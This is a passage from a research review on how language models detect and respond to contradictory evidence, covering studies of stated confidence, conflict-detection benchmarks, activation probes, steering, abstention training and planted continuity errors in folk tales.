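These gains would be hard to reproduce in ordinary use. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each arrangement of pages, but outside an experiment nobody knows in advance whether the first page retrieved is the false one. When they trained the classifier to predict large drops in confidence instead of wrong answers, it was worse than the model's raw confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The score's name is also slightly misleading, because the score predicts errors, not contradictions. It helped most when the model had read only one page, so there was nothing for that page to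 conflict with.

### Stated confidence when true and false sentences are mixed

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to state their confidence with each answer. They also measured token probabilities and how often repeated answers agreed. The questions came from science, trivia and school maths datasets.

The "conflicting evidence" in this study is a passage in which every sentence was replaced with a false counterpart, so it conflicts with the truth but not necessarily with itself. Models tended to be less confident with this evidence than with none, but the difference was not statistically significant overall. The only significant fall was in GPT-4o's stated confidence, which dropped by 4 to 5 points on each set of questions. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5's stated confidence rose from 74% to 93% after it read a false solution, while its accuracy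 fell from 8% to 2%.

Kim and colleagues also tested passages that do contradict themselves, which they made by taking a correct passage and adding negated versions of half its sentences. The table compares the results with those for the correct passage alone.

| Model and questions | Stated confidence, correct passage | Stated confidence, contradictory passage | Accuracy, correct passage | Accuracy, contradictory passage |
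|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 94.3% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 84.7% |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 92.2% | 92.5% | 87.9% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5, maths | 99.8% | 94.9% | 95.1% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o, science | 98.6% | 97.7% | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 93.3% | 92.6% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 99.1% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

On science and trivia questions, the contradictions barely changed the models' confidence or accuracy, so on average a drop in confidence wasn't warranted. A larger drop was warranted for GPT-3.5 on the maths problems, where its accuracy fell by 17 points but its confidence fell by only 5. Most of the small models that Han and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern.

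The models could stay accurate fairly easily because true sentences outnumbered false ones by two to one and the models often knew the answer already. When Kim and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false sentences on the science questions, confidence and accuracy still held up. The models probably relied partly on what they had learned in training, which would not help with a private record such as Dana's door log.

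### Recognising a conflict but still following repetition

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) gave models larger groups of documents, which is closer to what a search returns. The test used 1,635 contested yes/no questions, each with about nine web documents, including at least one on each side. The four models assigned documents to the correct side more than 76.2% of the time. When asked to look for a conflict, they detected it more than 89.8% of the time, but weak evidence still changed their answers.

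Naphade measured the documents' effect mainly by counting changed answers. Reading all the documents for a question changed the answer in 10–22% of cases, depending on the model. In a separate test on 200 questions, every document opposed the model's initial answer. Distinct documents reversed the answer in 63–68% of cases, while paraphrases of a single document reversed it in 70–77%. By Bayes' rule, a paraphrase of a document the model has already read should not change the odds.

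Naphade also repeated the test after first giving the models one document on each side. They then changed their answers much less often and needed more documents before they did. Some extra caution is sensible, because disagreement between two documents is a reason to trust documents of that kind less. If every document had a fixed reliability, the first two would cancel out and the later ones would have their full effect. In the largest open model, Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrases also became less persuasive relative to distinct documents, although this did not happen in some smaller models. Conflict therefore made the models harder to persuade, but this does not show that they became less certain.

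The study gives little information about how certain the models were. It describes its measure as token probability, but its printed prompt has the model write out a probability for each answer, which would be stated confidence. Averages can also hide large changes on individual questions. Llama 3.1 70B's average probability of "yes" moved only from 0.681 to 0.688 after it read all the documents, yet its answer changed on 12% of the questions, probably because rises on some questions cancelled falls on others.

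### Confidence in the wording of a report

Most users see neither a token probability nor a percentage. They judge how sure a model is by whether its sentences are firm or hedged. Liu and colleagues designed ConflictScore to check this wording against the sources. The method splits a response into single claims, and a language model labels each source document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. For claim $i$, let $D_i^+$ be the set of supporting documents and $D_i^-$ the set of contradicting ones. The method produces two scores:

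- The count score is the share of claims for which both sets contain at least one document.
- The ratio score is the average of $\frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+|+|D_i^-|}$ over the claims.

Lower scores are better, and a writer can lower them by hedging. For example, "Everyone should be vaccinated" conflicts with documents about people who have severe allergies. A sentence that recommends vaccination in general but mentions exceptions agrees with both those documents and the ones that recommend vaccination, since partial support counts as support.

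To test the method, Liu and colleagues built ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims with documents from existing datasets. The set includes differences of opinion, ambiguous names and planted false passages. They checked 50 of the method's errors by hand and traced 28 to wrong or outdated labels in those datasets. The recall of 90% and precision of 98% reported earlier may therefore be slightly too low.

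In the earlier test, where three models wrote from web passages that disagreed, about half the claims were contested even when the prompt asked for balance. The ratio scores were much lower, between 0.14 and 0.19, which implies that usually only a minority of documents contradicted a contested claim. Some firm wording may therefore have reflected the balance of the evidence, though a reader would still want to know that some documents disagreed.

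A conflict between sources does not always make a wrong answer more likely. Liu and colleagues also gave four models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, along with documents from a web search. They used ConflictScore to find the questions on which the documents disagreed about the model's answer. Three of the models were about as accurate on those questions (82–83%) as on the whole test (81–84%), so lowering their confidence at every disagreement would have done little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was right on 77% of those questions and 85% overall.

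Telling the models about the conflicts still improved their answers. When the researchers showed them the detected conflicts and asked for a new answer, the models corrected 37–74% of their wrong answers on those questions and changed only 2–4% of their right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy on the whole test rose by 1 to 4 points. A plain instruction to pay attention to the evidence produced a smaller gain for every model.

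### Two leading models and opposite experimental results

Kim and colleagues measured stated confidence, but the two models they tested date from 2024. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in July and August 2026, with both models reasoning at high effort. The models read short records of biology experiments and stated the probability that a hypothesis was true, for example that a drug makes a gene more active in a certain line of cancer cells.

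For their test of conflict, the researchers picked a record that clearly supported the hypothesis and made a copy with the result reversed. They asked the model for a probability with no evidence, with each record alone, and with both together. They averaged the results for the two possible orders, so that any effect of order would cancel out. By Bayes' rule, the two records together should multiply the odds by the product of their separate effects. The researchers measured the departure from this as

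$$\left|\log B_{\text{both}}-\log\left(B_{\text{for}}\,B_{\text{against}}\right)\right|$$

where each $B$ is the factor by which the evidence changed the model's odds. They report the result in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm. The last column of the table puts the departures in more familiar terms. If two records should leave the probability at 0.50, it shows how far a departure of that size could push it. The push could equally be downwards.

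| Model | Departure (decibans) | Probability instead of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.55 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 2.87 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 7.54 | 0.85 |

GPT-5.6 Sol combined the opposing records almost exactly as its responses to each record alone implied, and Claude Opus 5 came fairly close. Order also had little effect on either model. In another test, Igoe and colleagues moved one strong record to different positions among ten. This had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Opus 5 gave the record slightly less weight when it came first. Reasoning may partly explain the contrast with the small models tested on health questions, because it also reduced the effect of position in Qwen3-30B.

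These results don't show that the two leading models lower their confidence by the right amount, because a model that ignored both records would have a departure of zero. Consistent answers can also be poorly calibrated. Over the whole benchmark, the two models' stated probabilities differed from the true frequencies by an average of 24 to 26 percentage points, and always answering 50% would have scored better. The models could not have known that half the hypotheses were true by design, but telling them to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly.

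The opposing records also report opposite results for the same experiment. A careful scientist would suspect an error in one of them and say so. The test measured only the final probability, so it doesn't show whether the models did this. The models might respond differently to conflicting testimony or logs than to these short numerical records.

### Training confidence to follow the evidence

Igoe and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B to state better probabilities. The model received a reward of $1-(p-\theta)^2$, where $p$ is its stated probability and $\theta$ is 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if it was false. If the real chance is $q$, the average penalty for stating $p$ is

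$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$$

which is smallest when $p=q$, so the model earns the most by stating the real chance. For the version without reasoning, the average gap between stated probability and true frequency fell from 31 percentage points to 3. Its departure on the opposing records fell from 7.54 decibans to 0.94. Another version, which produced a number directly instead of writing one, made better forecasts overall but still had a departure of 4.16. Good average forecasts therefore don't guarantee that a model will handle conflicting records consistently.

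*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) presents SuffiCE, a method that trains token-probability confidence instead. The researchers made several versions of each question with different parts of the evidence and had a model answer each version ten times. For each version, they then gave the model a choice between answering and seeking more information, and trained its probability of choosing to answer to match the share of its ten answers that were correct. When the trained model is used, it can give this confidence before it writes an answer.

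The researchers tested four models on two sets of medical cases and on questions that require three linked facts. Training reduced the average squared gap between confidence and success rate by 20–60%. On questions where each fact leads to the next, a model given only the first two facts was right 6% of the time. Its confidence was 0.71 before training and 0.16 afterwards. Training also made confidence more useful for deciding when to abstain. On questions from a medical licensing exam, accuracy on the half the model was most confident about rose from 65% to 74%.

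These experiments removed evidence or added irrelevant paragraphs but did not add contradictions. When Li and colleagues trained a model only on questions with complete evidence, its confidence was worse on every measure than with the full method, which suggests that the training would have to include contradictions. In principle, the method would be simple to extend to contradictory files. If a model correctly named the person at the keyboard in five of ten attempts, its target confidence for that file would be 0.50.

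The training files would need to vary the order of the records and the number of copies of each. If the true record always came first in training, a model that tended to base its answers on the first record would usually be right, so it would learn to be confident. It would then be just as confident about a real file in which the false record came first.

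## Why do models pass over contradictions they can detect?

Models miss some contradictions because they never work them out, and they seem to register others without changing their answer. How much they report also depends heavily on the task. In the maths study described earlier, o4-mini reported few of the planted errors until the prompt told it to check for them.

Four explanations could account for the silence, and several may apply to the same answer:

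- The model never compares the passages, so it has nothing to report.
- The model registers the conflict, but the task doesn't call for mentioning it.
- The model settles the conflict by a shortcut, such as following the first statement or the most repeated one.
- Training has rewarded the model for giving answers, so it gives one even when the evidence doesn't support it.

It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it missed a contradiction or noticed it without reporting it. An instruction to check may prompt the model to compare the passages, or it may only prompt it to report a conflict it had already noticed. Either explanation could therefore account for the tax study's gap between solving and checking.

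### Contradictions that models cannot work out

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) described an invented map by giving the positions of objects relative to each other. They supplied as many statements as there were objects, one more than needed to link them all, and the statements contradicted each other. With three towns, for example, the statements might put B east of A, C east of B, and A east of C. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. The researchers asked the model for the direction of one object from another and told it to answer "INCONSISTENT" if the information was contradictory.

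GPT-4o flagged the contradiction in 15% of 380 trials, and o4-mini flagged it in 98.95%. The table lists these rates next to the models' error scores on a consistent map of the same kind, with ranges covering the east–west and north–south directions.

| Model | Error score on a consistent map | Flagged the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0–3% | 98.95% |
| o1-mini | 6% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26–27% | 58.4% |
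| DeepSeek-V3 | 74–81% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o | 72–73% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76–77% | 9.5% |

The models that could work out the positions mostly found the contradiction. GPT-4o could rarely place the objects even on a consistent map, so it probably failed to flag contradictions because it hadn't worked out the relations. Ability isn't the only factor, though, since DeepSeek-V3 did no better than GPT-4o on the consistent map and still flagged more than twice as many contradictions.

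Lin and colleagues do not report how often models answered "INCONSISTENT" when there was no contradiction, so a model that gave that answer too readily would score well on this test. There were 380 trials, which is the number of ordered pairs among 20 objects, so all of them may be questions about a single contradictory map. If so, the percentages are less general than they appear.

### Reading a conflict from a model's activations

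Researchers can also look for signs of a conflict inside the model. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as activations. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, has 34 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token in each. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one such list, $h$, and computes

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to turn the total into a probability that the input contains a conflict. Researchers choose the weights $w$ using labeled examples, then test the probe on other examples. If it does well, the activations in that layer differ systematically between conflicting and consistent inputs, whatever the model writes.

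Yang and colleagues trained such probes on their ContextConflict dataset, which they published in September 2026. It has 5,781 samples of six types. The last column describes the probes' results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type | Samples | What the passages contain | Where the probe works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 1,004 | True and false claims | Later layers |
| Inferential | 787 | Reasoning that leads to different conclusions | Later layers |
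| Temporal | 960 | Facts from different dates | From early layers on |
| Ambiguity | 1,000 | Different people or things with one name | From early layers on |
| Granularity | 1,020 | Compatible answers at different levels of detail | Early and late layers |
| Perspective | 1,010 | Opposing views | Middle layers |

Only the misinformation and inferential types regularly contain contradictions in the sense used here. The others are mostly updates, differences of detail, shared names and disagreements of opinion.

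For most types, the probes reached an AUC above 0.85 in the middle or later layers. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC reported earlier for CLAIRE, so guessing would give 0.50. A second model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed similar patterns. Yet Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 27.5% of the misinformation questions and 24.8% of the inferential ones. Its activations appear to contain information about conflicts that its answers don't reflect.

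The probes did worse on implicit conflicts than on explicit ones. For inferential conflicts, they separated explicit cases well in every layer, but their performance on implicit cases started lower and declined in the final layers. For perspective conflicts, they did well on sentences that directly support or oppose a claim, but stayed near chance on news articles whose slant shows only in what they emphasise. The model may never compare the conflicting pieces of evidence when the conflict is implicit. However, the explicit and implicit cases came from different datasets, so differences in subject and style could explain some of the gap.

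The high scores may also have a simpler cause, the length of the input. The probes learned to tell each conflicting sample from a consistent twin, and Yang and colleagues made most of the twins by deleting passages. In their printed example of misinformation, only one of the three passages is true, so the twin would have just that passage, and a probe could recognize it by its length. Temporal and ambiguity samples average only two or three passages, so many of their twins probably contain just one, and the probes separated these types earliest. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the probes failed on the news articles even though those twins had also lost passages. Replacing each false passage with a true one of equal length would have made a better test.

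*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) is a much smaller study of Gemma 3 4B that controlled for length and wording. Its 85 statements came from 17 cases, many of them philosophical. One statement describes a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and its coherent counterpart describes a square drawn inside a circle. Lee asked the model to label each statement coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and recorded its activations just before it answered.

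A probe at layer 18 separated coherent statements from incoherent ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.79. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two groups, so guessing would give 0.50. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements reached at most 0.54. Gemma's own labels, grouped into coherent and incoherent, scored 0.67. It labeled 93% of the incoherent statements as incoherent, but also 59% of the coherent ones, and it called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes. Gemma thus seems to detect that something is odd more reliably than it identifies what is wrong. Lee also distinguishes contradiction from falsehood, since a false statement can be coherent. A probe for coherence therefore wouldn't show which of Dana's records is false.

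Lee prompted the model to judge coherence, so the study doesn't show that the same signal would arise during another task. The ContextConflict probes come closer to testing this, because their prompts were to answer a question or summarise the passages.

Neither study shows that the model uses the information. Researchers fit a probe using the correct labels, and the model's later layers may never combine the activations the way the probe does. A probe might also detect whether a document uses British spelling, even if spelling has no effect on the answer. To show that a model uses a conflict signal, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken the signal and see whether the answer changes. For example, they could strengthen it while a model reads Dana's records and check whether the model starts to mention the conflict. They would also need to check that the same change doesn't make the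 model report conflicts in consistent records.

### Shortcuts for choosing a side

Yang and colleagues did alter activations, but to counter a preference for the first passage rather than to test the conflict signal. They had measured each passage's contribution to a model's summary by how much more predictable the summary became to a separate small model when that passage was present. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries, the first passage supplied 69% of the total contribution for ambiguous names (an equal share would have been roughly 34%), 38% for granularity (roughly 19%) and 35% for perspective (roughly 22%). When they shuffled the passages, whichever came first still contributed the most, so position mattered independently of content.

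Their steering method tries to even out these contributions without retraining the model. For a question with $K$ passages, the researchers record the activations $a_1,\dots,a_K$ that each passage produces alone and the activations $c$ that all the passages produce together. They treat the average of the separate activations as a neutral point:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}a_i$$

They average $\mu$ and $c$ over a fifth of the samples, subtract the average $c$ from the average $\mu$, and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction $u$ for each layer. As the model answers the remaining questions, they add $u$ to its activations, which moves the activations towards the neutral point. The table compares the results with those of context-aware steering, which makes a model rely more on the supplied passages in general.

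| Model and method | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 24.8% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Context-aware steering | 34.2% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Steering towards the neutral point | 37.0% | 35.4% | 38.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no steering | 35.7% | 51.8% | 63.2% |
| Context-aware steering | 42.1% | 52.6% | 65.5% |
| Steering towards the neutral point | 45.7% | 56.0% | 64.1% |

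Yang and colleagues regard these gains as causal evidence that the bias lies in the model's internal representations. But for Llama, context-aware steering achieved more than half of the improvement on every type without targeting position, so much of the benefit may come from paying more attention to the passages. The accuracy scores also measure only whether the model chose the right answer, not whether it mentioned the conflict.

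A shortcut can explain which statement a model adopts, as repetition did for the invented capitals, but not why the model leaves out the other one. A model that follows the first of two passages might never have compared them, or it might have noticed the conflict and then chosen by position.

### Noticing the conflict and answering anyway

Some models write down that the evidence conflicts and then ignore the conflict. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) use the term "logic inertia" for a model's tendency to keep following a familiar line of deduction when the premises are inconsistent. One of their puzzles states that Anne is green or blue, and that either colour makes her cold. Cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice, so Anne must be cold and nice. The contradictory version adds that she is either not cold or not nice.

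Three small models trained on such puzzles solved 100% of them in their original form but 0% of the contradictory versions. This drop exaggerates the problem because it depends on a scoring convention. Bao and colleagues label every question about a contradictory puzzle "False", and these models got credit for a puzzle only if they answered "False" to all its questions. A model could therefore fail despite noticing the contradiction if it didn't follow the convention, or pass by answering "False" to everything. When the researchers scored each question separately, GPT-4o got 56.0% right and Gemma 3 4B got 43.9%, while guessing would give 50%.

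GPT-4o's written reasoning shows that it often noticed a contradiction but ignored it in its conclusion. For example, given the premises that A is true, that A implies B, and that B is false, it would point out the inconsistency while checking the premises, then conclude that B must be true because A implies it. Bao and colleagues don't report how frequently this happened, so it may explain only some of the wrong answers.

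Questions with no answer provide similar evidence. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on an existing dataset of maths problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or had no solution, so the models couldn't have assumed that the task required an answer. The models still abstained on only 17–54% of the problems, depending on the model.

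The researchers then interrupted the models' reasoning at intermediate points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had originally run out of space without reaching a conclusion, an interruption produced a correct "I don't know". Probes could also distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, mostly with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. However, long reasoning gives a model many chances to abstain, and a single abstention may not reflect a settled judgement. The researchers also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, but asking this revealed that it was.

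Liu and colleagues used the probe's signal to decide when to push a model towards abstaining. This raised the abstention rate from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by one to two percentage points. An outside program can therefore use the signal, even if the model makes little use of it on its own. Most of these problems were missing information, so the method might work differently on contradictory evidence.

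*Silent Arbitration* studied a similar problem by giving models conflicting roles instead of contradictory evidence. The models acknowledged the incompatibility far more often when asked directly than while doing a task. Lee and colleagues found that only 22% of the task responses stated the incompatibility outright, but another 36% mentioned some tension between the roles.

### What training rewards

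Developers often train reasoning models on problems with known answers and reward them for getting the answer right. Suppose a model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I can't tell". If its best guess has probability $p$ of being correct, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns nothing, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs $c$, the average reward for guessing is

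$$p-c(1-p)$$

which is positive only when $p>c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 1, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. Without penalties or training problems that reward abstention, the model has no reason to learn to abstain.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this effect. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that call for abstention, which it defines to include expressing doubt or pointing out a flaw in the question. In one, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and supplies the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. The reasoning models often gave definite final answers even when their reasoning had expressed uncertainty. Allowing them to reason for longer improved their accuracy but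 generally reduced abstention further.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Tülu 3 models at successive stages of training. The models abstained less after the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. This is fairly direct evidence that the reward affects abstention. But none of the benchmark's six categories covers conflict within the supplied evidence. They are unknown answers, false premises, outdated knowledge, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent.

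Models trained to reason often do better on contradictions. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* tested sixteen openly downloadable models in November 2026 with rules about meaningless tokens. A typical problem states that X0 is true, that X0 implies X1, that X1 implies X2, and so on up to X5. It also states that X2 is false, then asks whether X5 is true. Models could answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct.

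Six of the seven instruction-tuned models never answered "Indeterminate", and the seventh did so once in 320 attempts. The nine reasoning models gave that answer 7.5% to 72.5% of the time. Inability to follow the rules can't explain the failures, because most of the sixteen models were nearly perfect on consistent chains of up to 128 steps, and the contradiction here is two steps from the start. The effect of the contradictory statement's position varied by model. A DeepSeek reasoning model built on Llama 8B chose "Indeterminate" in 90% of cases when the statement came last and 55% when it came first. Two larger reasoning models did better when it came first.

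### Why the results on reasoning differ

The disagreement is especially clear in DeepSeek's Llama-based models. In the logic-chain test, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 72.5%, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored zero. But the larger model in the same series is one of the two that abstained less in AbstentionBench. The tests contain different flaws and offer different answers.

| Test | Flaw | Way to report it | Results |
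|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | Contradictory positions | "INCONSISTENT", with an instruction on when to use it | GPT-4o 15%, o4-mini 98.95% |
| Logic chains | A statement that contradicts a deduction | "Indeterminate", with no instruction to use it for contradictions | Instruction-tuned models 0–0.3%, reasoning models 7.5–72.5% |
| AbstentionBench | Missing facts, false premises and other obstacles | Free text, with no reminder in the main test | 24% less abstention after reasoning training |

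An instruction to answer "INCONSISTENT" when information conflicts makes the expected response clear. "Indeterminate" is less clear, because it could mean that the premises are insufficient to settle the question. "True" is also defensible, because in classical logic every conclusion follows from contradictory premises. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* acknowledges that its scores may partly reflect how models interpreted the labels. The instruction-tuned models were also limited to 128 output tokens, compared with 6,144 or more for the reasoning models, which may explain some of the difference between them.

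Wording probably explains part of the disagreement. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) made models abstain more often, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. Telling models in the logic-chain test to answer "Indeterminate" when premises contradict each other would show how much of the failure came from the labels.

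Whether reasoning helps also depends on the kind of flaw. Step-by-step work can expose a contradiction when two lines of reasoning lead to different results, as they can on the inconsistent map. A missing fact doesn't produce conflicting results, and the reasoning models in AbstentionBench often invented the missing context and carried on. Reasoning could therefore help a model find contradictions while making it less likely to say that it lacks information. But it helps find a contradiction only if it uses both conflicting statements. In the tax study, a model could calculate the tax from one filing status without using the sentence that contradicted it.

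Training can also reward models for stopping at a contradiction. Bao and colleagues taught models to check the premises before making deductions, then in the final stage of training gave them 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Since "False" was the correct answer to every question about a contradictory puzzle, models lost points by continuing the usual deduction. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then solved all the contradictory test puzzles, but these came from the same template as the training puzzles, so the result doesn't show that the model could handle ordinary documents.

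It is also unclear how much the checking step contributed. The paper gives two incompatible scores on contradictory puzzles for a version trained on mixed data without that step, 97.2% in one table and 0% in another. In a separate test on ordinary sentences, a smaller model with the full training identified 89.4% of contradictory pairs, up from 34.1% with standard training. That test contained only contradictory pairs, so it didn't measure whether the model had also become more likely to label consistent pairs as contradictory.

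## Can models find the flaw in an invented story or false testimony?

Models find some of these flaws, but those that find the most also report many that aren't there. In a test on short stories, the best model located 72% of planted flaws and wrongly flagged about 41% of the sound stories. In a test built from courtroom games, the best model solved 46% of the puzzles from a short description of the evidence, and did better with the full transcript of the case. In both tests, the models were told what to look for.

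### Planting a flaw in a folk tale

ContraDoc found that contradictions are harder to spot in stories than in news or encyclopedia articles. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a test from stories alone. They define a continuity error much as Chadalapaka and colleagues did, as a statement whose negation follows from the rest of the story, but they also let the reader draw on ordinary beliefs. In simplified notation, a statement $\phi$ in a story made up of statements $\mathcal{F}$ is an error if

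$$(\mathcal{F}\setminus\{\phi\})\cup B\models\neg\phi$$

where $B$ contains the beliefs about the real world that the story gives no reason to drop. In *Citizen Kane*, for example, Kane dies alone, yet reporters spend the film trying to find out what his dying words meant. The plot contradicts itself only if the reader adds that nobody hears the last words of a man who dies alone. A talking dog in a fairy tale is not an error, because the story itself overrides the belief that dogs can't talk.

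The researchers planted errors in old stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. In one folk tale, a traveller with a white bear asks for shelter at Halvor's cottage on Christmas Eve. Halvor warns him that trolls invade the house that night every year and drive the family out. The family lays out food for the trolls and leaves, but the traveller and the bear stay. When the trolls arrive, one mistakes the bear for a cat and pokes a sausage at its nose, and the bear chases them all away. A year later, a troll asks Halvor whether he still has his big cat. Halvor replies that she is at home with seven kittens, all bigger and fiercer than she is, and the trolls never come back.

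Planting an error takes five steps:

1. A language model divides the story into three acts and lists the facts established in the first. It rates how much each fact matters to the later plot, and the program keeps those of moderate importance.
2. A model rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false, changing whatever else has to change.
3. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
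4. GPT-4o reads the result with the changed lines marked. The story survives only if GPT-4o finds a contradiction in at least four of five attempts.
5. At least three people judge whether the error is real, and the majority decides.

In the flawed version of Halvor's tale, the family still sets the tables, but the trolls are puzzled to find their usual feast missing. The troll with the sausage now takes it from his own supply, which makes sense only if nobody has cooked.

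About 300 stories reached the fifth step, and 207 passed. The test counts the later statement as the error, since the opening of a story establishes its facts. An investigator can't use this rule, because the order of documents in a file doesn't show which one is false.

The researchers added 207 stories in their original form as controls. A model might recognise an original from its training, or notice a modern sentence in a nineteenth-century tale, without seeing any contradiction. As a check, the researchers replaced the originals with stories in which a model had changed the chosen fact from beginning to end. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same, so these clues probably didn't help them much. (Nobody checked that the replacements were consistent.)

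The originals could also contain real errors. People reviewed 145 flaws that four models had reported in them and accepted 17 as real, and the researchers left those cases out of the final scores.

### Scores on short and long stories

The task is to determine whether the story contains an error and, if so, to quote the sentence that introduces it and the earlier sentence it contradicts. The short stories average about 730 words. A second set contains 200 fairy tales that average about 2,700 words, and 97 of them are flawed. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall, so its figures are approximate.

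| Model | Flawed stories flagged (short / long) | Flaws located (short / long) | Sound stories flagged (short / long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 87% / 81% | 72% / 46% | 41% / 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% / 77% | 64% / 33% | 31% / 64% |
| GPT-4o | 51% / 72% | 34% / 27% | 31% / 58% |
| o1, medium effort | 42% / 29% | 32% / 12% | 2% / 9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 57% / 84% | 25% / 6% | 31% / 93% |

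These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. GPT-4o recognised every planted error when the changed lines were marked, but without that help it located only about a third of them in the short stories. Most of its misses therefore came from failing to find the right sentences rather than from misjudging them.

Every model in the table located fewer flaws in the longer stories. Ahuja and colleagues also calculated a combined score that gives credit for locating flaws and for leaving sound stories alone. On the long set, a program that always answered "no error" would get 51%, and o1, the best model in the table, got 53%. Length may not be the only cause, since the long set contains only fairy tales while the short one also includes myths, legends and historical fiction. But scores also tended to fall within the short set as stories got longer.

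More reasoning didn't reliably help. When the researchers raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high on the long stories, the share of flawed stories it flagged rose from 16% to 84%, but the share of sound stories it flagged also rose, from about 12% to 93%. It still located almost none of the flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode did help on short stories, raising the share of flaws located from 67% to 72% and cutting false flags from about 56% to 41%.

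Nine undergraduates studying English read 50 of the short stories, with three readers for each. They were right about whether a story had a flaw 76% of the time, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They flagged 64% of the flawed stories and about 12% of the sound ones. The students' mistakes came mostly from overlooking details, whereas the models often misread passages that were consistent.

Professional writers did much worse in a later study. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors. Two web novelists found 14% of the errors on average, while a checker based on o4-mini found 55%, with a precision of 88%. The novelists checked all 200 stories in two days for a dollar a story, so haste could explain much of their low score. A fifth of the errors concern narration and style, such as a sudden change of tone, and aren't contradictions.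 Excluding those, the checker found 60% of the errors.

### When a character lies

Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the planted error in Halvor's tale. It instead flagged as an error that Halvor talks about the bear as his own, although it belonged to a traveller on his way to the king of Denmark. But Halvor is bluffing, and the bluff is the point of the story. In this run, a second call to the model checked the proposed flaw and approved it.

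Ahuja and colleagues found several mistakes of this kind. GPT-4o called it a contradiction when a merchant promised a woman food in exchange for a pearl and then broke his promise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected when a murdered dog returned to give evidence in court, though the dog had been talking since the start of the story. The models also lost track of simple facts. GPT-4o read that a widow had lost seven sons and still had a young one, then said it was impossible for the young one to grow up.

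The mistakes about lying matter most for testimony, because an interview file may contain many lies. A transcript can accurately record Halvor's false claim that the bear is at home, so a model that treats the lie as an error in the file has misunderstood the file. But an investigator would want to know that Halvor's claim conflicts with the traveller's plans for the bear. Although the benchmark counts Claude's remark as a false alarm, a similar remark could be a useful lead in an investigation if the model attributed the claim to the person who made it.

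### Flaws that models add when they rewrite

Ahuja and colleagues also checked whether models introduce contradictions when they rewrite stories. They had models condense 200 fairy tales to about 1,000 words each and retell 207 stories in a modern setting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then looked for continuity errors in the new versions, and a second call checked each error it proposed.

| Task | Original stories flagged | Model with the fewest flags |
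|---|---|---|
| Summary | 31% | 45% (GPT-4o) |
| Modern retelling | 14% | 27% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

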